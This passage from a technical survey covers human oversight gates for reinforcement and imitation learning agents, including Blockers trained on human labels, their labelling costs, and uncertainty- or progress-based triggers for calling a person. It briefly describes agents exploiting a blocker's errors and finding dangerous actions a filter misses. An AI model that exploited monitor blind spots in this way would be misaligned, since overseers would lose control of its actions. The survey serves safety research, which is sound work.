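A simpler design would drop the Blocker after the first phase and rely on the penalty. Saunders and colleagues tested this with agents that a person had protected at first. Afterwards, catastrophic actions went through and brought a large negative reward. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded the highest total score an agent could reach, so causing a catastrophe could never pay. (In Space Invaders the learning algorithm cut every reward to between −1 and 1, which ruled out a penalty of that size.)

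These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a Pong agent trained with the Blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

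| Choice of action | Agent still learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| By probability | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | Yes | 0.079 |
| By probability | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | No | 0 |

The attempts fell when learning stopped but not when the agent always took its most probable action, so random choices were not the main cause. The researchers conclude that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier because training on new data changes the same weights. An agent that has learned to avoid the zone no longer experiences the penalty, so nothing maintains what it learned. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. Eventually such an agent tries the action again and has to relearn the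 penalty.

The Blocker doesn't forget, because its weights are frozen, but it has to stay in place permanently. The Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes for as long as it kept learning, and only the Blocker stopped these attempts from succeeding.

### Using the same Blocker for other agents

The Pong Blocker learned from a person overseeing an agent trained with A3C, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Saunders and colleagues then used it, without retraining, to oversee A3C agents with different networks and settings, and an agent trained with Double DQN, which learns action values instead. They also tested it on an A3C agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents could still master the game.

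This result matters because researchers usually train many agents before one works, and a reusable Blocker spreads the labelling effort over all of them. But Pong is an easy case, because the forbidden zone is a fixed strip of the screen and an agent cannot enter it in a way that looks new. In Road Runner, an agent can die in many places and in many ways, and the Blocker failed even against the agent that had supplied its training data.

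### What the labels cost

The person's time C is the time per decision, t, multiplied by the number of decisions. Most decisions concern safe actions, while the Blocker needs a certain number N of catastrophic examples. If ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, the total number of decisions is ρ × N, and

C = t × ρ × N

In Pong, a decision took 0.8 seconds on average, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

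0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours

The value of ρ was this low only because the agent was new and kept trying to enter the zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the penalty, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the cost would have been

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million s ≈ 111 days

of watching without a break, or 333 working days of eight hours. The concept to be learned would have been exactly the same.

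Training the Blocker therefore takes more supervision when the agent is competent, because the agent makes fewer mistakes and the overseer has to watch more safe behaviour to collect the same number of examples of dangerous actions. Penalising blocked actions has the same effect, since it teaches the agent to stop attempting them. An agent that learns from less data would need less supervision overall, but it would also stop attempting catastrophic actions sooner. A careful agent's failures probably occur in unusual situations, for which the Blocker has the fewest examples.

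This happened in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left, and once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed at the edge of the screen, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a full set of examples would have taken 70 hours. They cut this to about four hours by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

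Compared with constant supervision, the saving was still large. In the shorter version of the work that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018, labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and the agent needed 5 million frames to reach its final level. At that rate, watching the whole run would have taken 500 hours. (The published figure is 125 hours, which doesn't match the rate given.)

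The researchers did not expect the saving to carry over to harder tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year. The researchers proposed several ways to reduce the time people spend watching, including having agents seek out catastrophes early, calling the person only in unfamiliar situations, and having agents learn a model of their surroundings.

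### Successors that plan ahead

Two later projects took up the last proposal. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions, so it can test plans against those predictions before carrying them out. In principle, it needs less real experience and therefore less human supervision.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani et al., 2019) uses planning early in training. The system first explores at random for 50 episodes to learn a predictive model. For the next 150 episodes, a planner generates random sequences of actions, predicts the reward of each and carries out the first step of the best one. A model-free agent then gets its starting policy from the successful attempts and improves it for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous actions for only the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000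 steps, and a Blocker does so from then on.

The test tasks were two small grid worlds, one with fire to avoid and one with water. With a Blocker, the planning system entered a catastrophic state 7 times in the fire grid and 22 times in the water grid, compared with 54 and 157 times for a model-free agent with a Blocker. Planning accounts for much of this difference, since the planning system had 49 and 100 catastrophes without a Blocker. Adding the Blocker prevented most of these. The model-free agent's Blocker helped much less in the water grid, reducing catastrophes from 188 to 157.

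Prakash and colleagues also compared Blockers trained on different numbers of human decisions in the water grid. Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the Blocker catches.

| Human decisions | Accuracy, data from planner | Accuracy, data from model-free agent | Recall, planner | Recall, model-free agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% | 100% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
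| 1,000 | 89% | 78% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The Blocker was more accurate after 1,000 decisions with the planner's data than after 2,000 with the model-free agent's, so planning roughly halved the labelling needed. The researchers attribute this to the planner moving around more randomly, which gave the Blocker a wider range of situations to learn from. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Average recall was slightly lower with the planner's data (98.0%, compared with 98.5% without it), although the researchers describe it as higher.

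At HIRL's 0.8 seconds per decision, 1,000 decisions would take about 13 minutes. Supervision takes so little time mostly because the tasks are small. The fire grid has 16 squares and four possible moves, or 64 combinations of state and action, so a person who judges 1,000 moves can see each combination many times. The 7 catastrophes that remained even in this small environment are a reason for caution about larger ones.

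Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, dealt with a different weakness of HIRL, its restriction to dangers that an agent can avoid at the last moment. A car at high speed needs to brake long before it reaches an obstacle, so a gate that judges only the next action fires too late. Their system, MBHI, uses the learned model to predict where the agent's current policy will take it over the next few steps, and applies the Blocker to each predicted step:

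p = the highest average Blocker score over the next C predicted steps

Averaging over four Blockers and several copies of the predictive model limits the influence of any single error. If p reaches the threshold, a planner takes over and searches for a sequence of actions that earns reward and avoids danger.

Xu and colleagues tested this on two versions of a task in which a puck must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one version the puck can stop within a single step, and MBHI looked one step ahead. In the other, the puck has weak brakes and needs about 12 steps to stop from full speed, and MBHI looked ten steps ahead. They gave HIRL the same Blocker and the same planner for replacing actions, but no look-ahead. HIRL prevented catastrophes when the puck could stop within one step, but failed with the weak brakes and in three other tasks with a simulated arm and a four-legged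 robot. MBHI had almost no catastrophes with either puck and clearly reduced them in the other tasks.

Looking ahead also lets the gate adapt to the agent even though the Blocker is frozen. HIRL's Blocker gives the same score to the same state and action throughout training. MBHI predicts where the current policy will lead, so it stops intervening in a state once the agent has learned to turn away in time. However, MBHI depends on a good predictive model, and someone has to know the task well enough to choose how far ahead to look.

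The experiments also supported the earlier finding on forgetting, as an agent without a Blocker kept causing catastrophes after its performance had levelled off. To keep the agent learning from its rare failures, MBHI stores safe and unsafe experiences separately and draws equally from both. PVP similarly balances human steps with the agent's own.

Human time did not fall. Supervision took about three hours for the puck and the arm and about five for the four-legged robot. The person only had to mark whether the agent was touching the obstacle, without predicting anything, which took about 0.1 seconds per decision. At that speed, three to five hours amount to 108,000 to 180,000 decisions, several times as many as in HIRL.

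| Experiment | Time per decision | Decisions | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | 0.8 s | about 20,000 | 4.4 h |
| Saunders and colleagues, Space Invaders | about 0.4 s | about 40,000 | 4 h |
| Prakash and colleagues, grid worlds | not given | up to 1,000 | not given |
| Xu and colleagues, five control tasks | 0.1 s | about 108,000 to 180,000 | 3 to 5 h |

Xu and colleagues kept ρ low by withholding the penalty for catastrophes during the human phase, so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle too soon, and by sometimes starting the agent near the obstacle. Both steps are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine they would deliberately keep the agent incompetent near danger, which undermines the purpose of supervising it. Xu and colleagues suggest using existing records of accidents instead.

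### Blockers trained on human labels since 2025

Research on training real robots has since turned to other problems. Deng and colleagues conclude from their work on UniIntervene that the main problem is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure. Even Lin and colleagues' newer gate, which learns alongside the agent, still relies on a human to take over as a safety backstop. Blockers trained on human labels now appear mainly in work on safety filters, which check the actions of a policy that has already finished learning.

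Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles sweets. The system starts with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how z changes after each action. It learned from 1,300 recorded attempts, including 150 in which the operator deliberately spilled the sweets. The researchers labelled by hand the images in which a spill was visible, and trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative for a spill and positive otherwise. A second function extends these labels backwards in time:

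V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all possible actions. V is negative if a spill has happened or if every available action leads to one. People therefore need to label only failures they can see, and the computation finds the moment when failure becomes inevitable. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

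MBHI predicts what the current policy will do, whereas this filter checks whether failure can still be avoided. When V gets close to zero, a recovery policy takes over. The researchers tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 with it, and in 3 of those 4 only one sweet fell out. The filter also didn't stop a well-trained policy from doing its task. It worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and move differently. Neither policy was still learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would find and exploit the filter's errors as the Road Runner agent did.

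Two related projects address the limits of a fixed set of labels. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the operator specify a danger with an image while the robot is running, so a new danger doesn't require a new filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) covers dangers missing from the training data. In its example, a world model is trained on data in which no car enters a certain forbidden area. When the car approaches the area, the model predicts that it will suddenly reappear somewhere safe, and an ordinary filter lets it continue. The paper's filter measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble, as HG-DAgger does, and treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. A rule of this kind might have kept the Road Runner agent out of its unfamiliar corner, though nobody has tested it there.

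A filter that blocks dangerous actions can also refuse enough safe ones to keep an agent from finishing its task. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or a movable block, and the simulator supplied the safety labels. The paper compared three filters, with thresholds set so that each missed about 2% of dangerous actions. Two used the planner's own world model, one of them after additional training on safety labels. They refused 30% and 32% of safe actions, and the ball reached the goal in 39% and 32% of attempts, compared with 72% without a filter. The third, like HIRL's Blocker, used a separate image network trained only on the safety labels. It refused 16% of safe actions, and the ball still reached the goal in 72% of attempts.

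The planner's model learned to predict movement and discarded the block's position. Its filter missed only 2% of dangers overall but 15% of those caused by the block. The 2% rate also holds only if the actions being checked resemble the random ones used to set the threshold. An agent that learns to seek out dangerous actions the filter misses would break that condition.

Outside robotics, *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trained a blocker for agents that operate websites. Trained annotators explored 193 sites and rated 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. High-risk actions, such as deleting an account or sending an email, have serious or irreversible consequences. The annotators looked for consequential actions themselves instead of waiting for an agent to attempt them, so about one action in 4.5 was high-risk (ρ = 4.5 in the labour formula, compared with 166 in Pong).

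A model with seven billion parameters, trained on these labels, caught between 67% and 90% of high-risk actions, depending on the test set, up from 14 to 22% before this training. The 67% came from kinds of website absent from the training data. The model also raised false alarms about harmless intermediate steps, such as clicking a "Checkout" button that only opens the next page. Zheng and colleagues suggest predicting the outcome of each click to avoid these. They consider the results too unreliable for high-stakes use, since even a recall of 95% would let one risky action in 20 through. Their blocker pauses the agent and prompts the user to approve, reject or change the action, rather than choosing a replacement itself, so a person still has to be available.

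## Gates that call a person when the agent is unsure or at risk

HIRL's Blocker learns from people which actions are dangerous. Another family of gates estimates how likely the agent is to go wrong and calls a person when the estimate crosses a threshold. Researchers developed most of these gates for imitation learning, where the agent receives no reward. The gates build on DAgger and reduce the expert's workload by calling the expert in only some of the states the agent visits. The methods differ mainly in how they pick those states.

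### Predicted disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which treats a state as unsafe if the agent would act very differently from the expert:

d(s) = ‖agent's action − expert's action‖², and s is unsafe if d(s) > τ

Computing d(s) at every step would mean constantly asking the expert. SafeDAgger therefore trains a small neural network, the gate, to predict from the camera image whether d(s) exceeds the threshold τ. The training labels come from recorded drives, where a program can compare the agent's action with the expert's. When the gate predicts that d(s) exceeds τ, the expert takes over, and only these steps are added to the agent's training data. SafeDAgger retrains both the agent and the gate after each round.

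Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a car racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. They set τ at 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. At this setting, about 22% of the initial examples counted as unsafe. An agent trained by plain imitation drove the test tracks perfectly as long as the gate could call the expert, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the agent drove perfectly without the expert.

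Unlike a person, a program takes over instantly. In one additional run, the gate predicted the disagreement one second in advance and the results were similar, so a human driver could have at least a little warning.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A fixed limit on disagreement ignores how much error a situation allows. Far from a wall, a car can steer quite differently from the expert without harm, while close to the wall a small difference can cause a crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of the agent's doubt. As in HG-DAgger, the agent is an ensemble, here of K networks, and doubt is the variance of their proposed actions:

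doubt(s) = (1/K) · Σ ‖action of network k − mean action‖²

The agent keeps control only if its doubt, measured as the variance among the actions its networks propose, is at most χ and their mean action differs from the expert's by at most τ. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree near that data and disagree farther from it, so the variance measures how unfamiliar a state is. Menda and colleagues assume that unfamiliar states are also more dangerous, because a careful expert avoids danger and so leaves few demonstrations near it.

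They compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum, whose state is just two numbers, so they could map every state in which the agent had control. They set the thresholds so that the agent controlled an equally large region under each rule. This region surrounded the demonstrated states under the doubt rule, but under the disagreement rule it was scattered and included dangerous states where agent and expert agreed by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better agents for the same loss in the combined performance of agent and expert.

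However, the full rule doesn't reduce the expert's workload because, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes, the expert has to supply an action at every step. Later methods that call a person only when needed keep the doubt condition and drop the comparison.

### Separate thresholds for handing over and taking back control

With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, kept SafeDAgger's trigger for calling the person but made it harder for the agent to regain control:

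- hand over when the gate predicts a difference of at least β_H
- take back when the actual difference is below β_R, where β_R < β_H

During an intervention, the system can measure the difference directly, as AIM does. The thresholds are set apart, like those of a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C.

In the traffic cone example, the agent's and the person's actions differ by 1.17 at step 2 and 0.72 at step 3. A gate with a single threshold of 1 would return control at step 3, just as the agent tries to steer back too early. If β_R is 0.2, the person would keep control.

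LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions, so that the training data covers more of the surrounding states. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

B = L · C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each switch takes and D is the number of actions the person performs. Ten interventions of two actions each give 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40.

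On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. In a physical test, a robot had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person available to help and no further learning. The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's rules and 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's, which ended interventions too soon. LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger placed less burden on the person whenever a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action.

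### Novelty, risk and a budget of requests

Neither disagreement nor doubt measures whether the agent will succeed. Many tasks have a bottleneck, such as bringing a spoon to someone's mouth, where the demonstrations make the state familiar but small errors still matter. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined ensemble variance, which they call novelty, with an estimate of risk:

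risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

Q_goal is a value function whose only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so it estimates the discounted probability of success. The gate calls a person if novelty or risk is too high. Because of discounting, risk also rises with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, a state 50 steps from certain success has a risk of about 0.4.

The operator chooses a budget instead of setting the novelty and risk thresholds by hand. For a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the values in states the agent has visited. Either novelty or risk can trigger a request, so the total can reach about twice the budget. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. The agent regains control when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median.

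In this experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. The researchers gave each method 30 demonstrations and 10,000 further steps, then tested the trained agents on their own in 100 attempts. The averages for interventions and human actions cover only successful training attempts.

| Method | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone |
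|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger, person decides | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but received more than twice as many actions from them, so its agent also had more data to learn from. The extra data can't explain the whole improvement, because the version without novelty received 35.1 actions per attempt and reached only 49%. The gap was small on a real surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10. A further test, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots, measured the operators' experience as well as the robots' performance.

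### Asking for a reset after an irreversible mistake

A reinforcement learning agent sometimes needs a person to reset the scene more than to demonstrate an action. If a robot pushes an object off the table, nothing it does afterwards can earn reward. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still recover from its current state. Their method, PAINT, requests a reset when this probability falls below 0.5. It also gives irreversible states a lower value than anything the task rewards, so the agent learns to avoid them.

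The classifier needs relatively few labels from a person. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find where the states become irreversible by checking the middle of the recording, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 answers.

In simulated tasks with a mug and a peg, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The person would also have to answer about 1,000 questions about reversibility for the mug and 2,100 for the peg. A running robot that could fall onto its back was harder, requiring about 750 resets and 8,700 answers.

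PAINT calls for help only once the agent seems stuck, which is acceptable if a robot drops a mug but not if a car crashes. The classifier can also mislabel an irreversible state as reversible, especially if the agent first reaches such states late in training. The agent then keeps taking useless actions, and the call for help comes much later.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Dangerous steps are usually rare, so even a gate with a low false alarm rate can make mostly unnecessary requests. Suppose that 1 step in 200 is dangerous, and that a gate catches 95% of dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 steps:

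dangerous steps caught: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5  
false alarms: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199  
requests in total: about 247

Only 19% of the requests are warranted, and the gate still misses two or three dangerous steps. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, by an amount that depends on how well the gate's score separates safe steps from dangerous ones. The table assumes that the scores for safe steps and for dangerous steps follow bell curves of the same width.

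| Threshold | Dangers caught | False alarm rate | Requests | Warranted requests | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 8.5% | 894 | 6% | 0.5 |
| As above | 95% | 2% | 247 | 19% | 2.5 |
| Higher | 87% | 0.5% | 93 | 47% | 6.5 |
| Much higher | 73% | 0.1% | 46 | 79% | 13.6 |

As the threshold falls, each additional danger caught brings more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from the third row's value to the second's catches four more dangers, with about 37 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it again to the first row's value catches two more, with about 323 for each. That may be worthwhile if a missed danger means a collision, but hardly if it means a dropped cube.

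The share of requests that are warranted also falls as the agent learns. If only 1 step in 2,000 is dangerous and the gate's error rates stay the same, 10,000 steps bring about 205 requests, of which only about 5 are warranted. The agent has become ten times safer, but the person gets nearly as many calls as before. ThriftyDAgger's budget limits the number of requests, but its threshold is a percentile, so the top 1% of states lie above it even if none are dangerous.

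In these figures, each step counts as a separate request. In practice, alarms come in clusters and one intervention covers many steps, so the person faces fewer interruptions. A gate can also wait for several alarms in a row before calling the person. If errors at neighbouring steps were independent, requiring two alarms would cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.04%, while the catch rate would fall only from 95% to 90%. But neighbouring states look alike, so the real benefit is smaller.

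Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to choose a threshold with a known error rate, can set the catch rate in advance. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people watch a robot's policy and stop each run when it becomes unsafe. The method then computes a warning region that contains at least a share 1 − ε of the states people would call unsafe. Setting ε = 0.05 guarantees a catch rate of at least 95% but does not limit the false alarm rate. The guarantee applies to the policy that people watched, so the warning region would need to be recalibrated for an agent that keeps learning.

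### Why uncertainty is an imperfect stand-in for danger

Collisions in HG-DAgger's driving simulation showed that ensemble variance carries information about danger, but it can be high when the agent is safe and low when it is in danger. Suppose six networks each choose a steering command as the car approaches the traffic cone. If three steer left at 0.5 and three steer right at −0.5, the variance is 0.25, although either route is safe. If all six steer straight into the cone, the variance is 0, which can happen when every network learned the same mistake from the same demonstrations.

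Disagreement with the expert is a similarly imperfect sign of risk. A gripper can safely take a very different path from the expert's through empty space, but not while closing on an object. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method equates safety with familiarity, and that this fails where the expert has to pass close to danger.

Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, addressed the case of several good routes. Their agent is a diffusion policy, a network that produces a sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, it receives demonstrated actions with noise added and learns to recover them. The gate applies the same test to the agent's own plan:

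loss(s, plan) = average of ‖correct answer − network's answer‖² over many random additions of noise

The gate calls the expert when the loss stays above a high percentile of the losses on the training data, usually the 99th, for a set number of steps in a row, usually two. A familiar plan gives a low loss whether it goes left or right.

Lee and colleagues tested how well three gates predicted failure in simulated tasks, using 100 attempts per task. In one task, the robot pushed a T-shaped block after training on data from either one expert or two experts who rotated the block in opposite directions.

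| Task | Gate | Requests in failing attempts | Requests in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | Diff-DAgger | 88% | 23% |
| | Ensemble variance | 81% | 69% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 95% | 79% |
| Pushing, one expert | Diff-DAgger | 83% | 8% |
| | Ensemble variance | 100% | 89% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing, two experts | Diff-DAgger | 100% | 48% |
| | Ensemble variance | 29% | 10% |
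| | ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 34% |

(The published accuracy figures for a fourth task, inserting a plug, don't match its error rates, so the table leaves it out.)

With one expert, the ensemble gate requested help in almost every attempt. Small differences between the networks can grow over a long sequence of actions, which may explain these false alarms. With two experts, the gate missed most failures. Lee and colleagues think the experts' opposing strategies made the variance high even on the training data, so the threshold was too high to detect real failures.

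On real robots, Diff-DAgger's agents stacked a cube in 80% of trials and put bread into a toaster in 95%, compared with 60% and 80% for plain imitation. Diff-DAgger also uses one network instead of an ensemble of five, which helped make each round of training on the pushing task 7.8 times faster.

Another approach is to train a separate network to predict when the agent's actions are unreliable. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used this for robots that take written instructions and look up similar demonstrations as they work. Its learned predictor was better at identifying when to ask an expert than gates based on either the spread of the policy's action probabilities or how closely the retrieved demonstrations matched the current scene.

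### Thresholds that adjust to the expert's answers

All these thresholds depend on past data, which can become outdated if the expert changes strategy. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, used the expert's answers to update the robot's uncertainty while it works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval of half-width q around each predicted action and calls the expert when the interval is too wide. Each time it sees the expert's action, it makes the update

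q ← q + (η / p) · (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the share of such errors the designer accepts, η sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step. The full method adjusts the two ends of the interval separately. With α = 0.1 and η/p = 0.1, an error widens q by 0.09 and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.01, so the adjustments cancel out when one in ten of the expert's actions falls outside the interval.

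ConformalDAgger guarantees that, over a long run, the share of expert actions that fall outside its interval approaches α, even if the expert's behaviour changes. It gives no guarantee about how often the robot gets into danger or asks for help. In one test, the expert switched to a zigzag after a robot arm had learned to wipe a line with a straight stroke. After the change, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than EnsembleDAgger and learned the new stroke faster.

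The method also needs people to step in sometimes without being asked. If nobody corrects the robot while it is confident, it gets no evidence that its confidence is misplaced, and the interval stays narrow. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses conformal prediction to control how often an agent queries an expert.

### Watching progress instead of the policy

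Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, dropped the policy's uncertainty altogether. Their gate uses a general-purpose reward model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and estimates how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. It calls a person in either of two cases:

- over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its peak
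- over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend

The first rule detects a dropped object, and the second detects repeated missed grasps. Both resemble the loss of progress that typically came before human takeovers in *Q-OIL*. Because the gate doesn't use the policy's internals, the researchers could keep its settings fixed while the agent learned and reuse them on other tasks.

The gate was scored on four simulated tasks by averaging the share of failures that triggered it and the share of successes that didn't. With thresholds tuned for each task, the best average was at least 96% on every task. The gate was then tested on four tasks with a real robot arm, using one fixed setting. After two rounds of corrections, agents trained with it succeeded in 80%, 40%, 45% and 90% of trials, compared with 70%, 40%, 30% and 80% for Diff-DAgger and 55%, 25%, 50% and 80% for ThriftyDAgger.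 Each figure comes from 20 trials, so a difference of 10 points is only two trials.

Both older gates often called the person during successful attempts, especially in early rounds, so Diff-DAgger still raises false alarms. The progress gate rarely did this, but it responds only after something has gone wrong. A robot may therefore repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before help arrives. The researchers consider this unsuitable for high-risk settings and suggest adding a model that predicts failures.

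### The case for triggers that need no intervention labels

The main argument for most of these triggers is that nobody has to label the moments when a person should step in, because the triggers use information that training already produces or a model trained elsewhere.

| Method | Signal that calls a person | Data behind the signal |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger | Predicted difference from the expert | The expert's actions |
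| EnsembleDAgger, doubt rule | Variance among networks | The expert's actions |
| ThriftyDAgger | Variance, or a low chance of success | The expert's actions and a record of successes |
| PAINT | A low chance that the state is reversible | Human labels on visited states |
| Diff-DAgger | High loss on the agent's own plan | The expert's actions |
| Reward-DAgger | Falling or stalled progress | A reward model trained on other robot data |

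These gates avoid the late and noisy labels that come from records of human interventions. They can also call for help in a state where a tired supervisor would have noticed nothing. PAINT is a partial exception because it needs labels, but its labels mark whether a state is reversible, which is easier to judge than whether help would have been worthwhile.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, or a budget or error rate that determines it, and this choice replaces the supervisor's judgement of each situation. Cai and colleagues found that an uncertainty estimate often didn't match human-gated interventions in MetaDrive. They also point out that a fixed threshold can't adapt as the agent's policy changes, and designed AIM to imitate the expert's decisions about when to intervene instead.

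## Gates trained on human decisions and human judgements

In AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism), an expert watches the agent during the first one or two trajectories (complete drives or attempts) and takes over whenever necessary. Cai and colleagues train a gate on the record of these trajectories, and after that, the expert acts only when the gate requests help. In AGSA (Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy), the method of Xue and colleagues, the gate requests help from the beginning, with no initial watched phase, and a person judges whether each request was justified.

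### How AIM learns when to call

AIM's gate is a value function, Q_I(s, a), whose inputs are the state and the agent's proposed action. A high value means that the expert would probably step in. The labels come from the states in which the expert acted. In each of these states, AIM sets

- a target of −1 for the expert's action, because an agent that acts like the expert needs no help
- a target of +1 for the action the agent's current policy would choose, if it differs enough from the expert's

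The loss is

[Q_I(s, expert's action) + 1]² + f · [Q_I(s, agent's action) − 1]²

where f is 1 if ‖agent's action − expert's action‖² exceeds a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. When the agent has only a few discrete actions to choose from, f is 1 whenever the two actions differ. PVP's loss has the same form with the signs reversed, because its value function measures how good an action is, while AIM's measures how much the action needs correcting.

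At step 2 of the traffic cone example, the agent proposed (0.0, 0.5) and the expert chose (0.4, −0.6), a squared distance of 1.37. If ε is 0.3, the agent's action gets the label +1. AIM asks the current policy for a new action every time it trains on this state. Once the agent has learned to propose (0.3, −0.5), the squared distance is 0.02, so the proposal no longer gets the label +1. Its value also falls towards −1 because it is close to the expert's action. A gate based on ensemble variance does not compare the agent's action with the expert's.

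To reach states that the agent handled alone, AIM adds the term that PVP uses to carry values backwards:

[Q_I(s, executed action) − γ · max Q_I(s′, a′)]²

With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to a value of 1 ten steps later has a value of about 0.90, so the gate can call the human before the mistake happens. In the driving test described below, success fell from 82% to 57% without this term, and to 61% when Cai and colleagues used the labels as rewards instead of target values.

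Because AIM reverses PVP's signs, the maximum in this term picks out the next action most in need of correction, even if the agent would never choose it, instead of the best next action. Taken literally, the formula raises values around every state where some action would be a mistake, and works against the −1 labels on the expert's actions. The harm may be limited, because the gate's threshold depends on how the values rank and not on their size.

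AIM sets this threshold, β, by going through the states the agent has visited while in control and computing the value of the current policy's action in each. It places β so that a share δ of these values lies above it, and the gate is then

g(s, a) = 1 if Q_I(s, a) > β, and 0 otherwise

Cai and colleagues chose δ = 0.05 to balance safety in training against the burden of takeovers. With 1,000 stored states, 50 would trigger a call to the expert. A takeover can last many steps, so the expert's share of control can be much larger than 5%, and in the driving test it was 24%.

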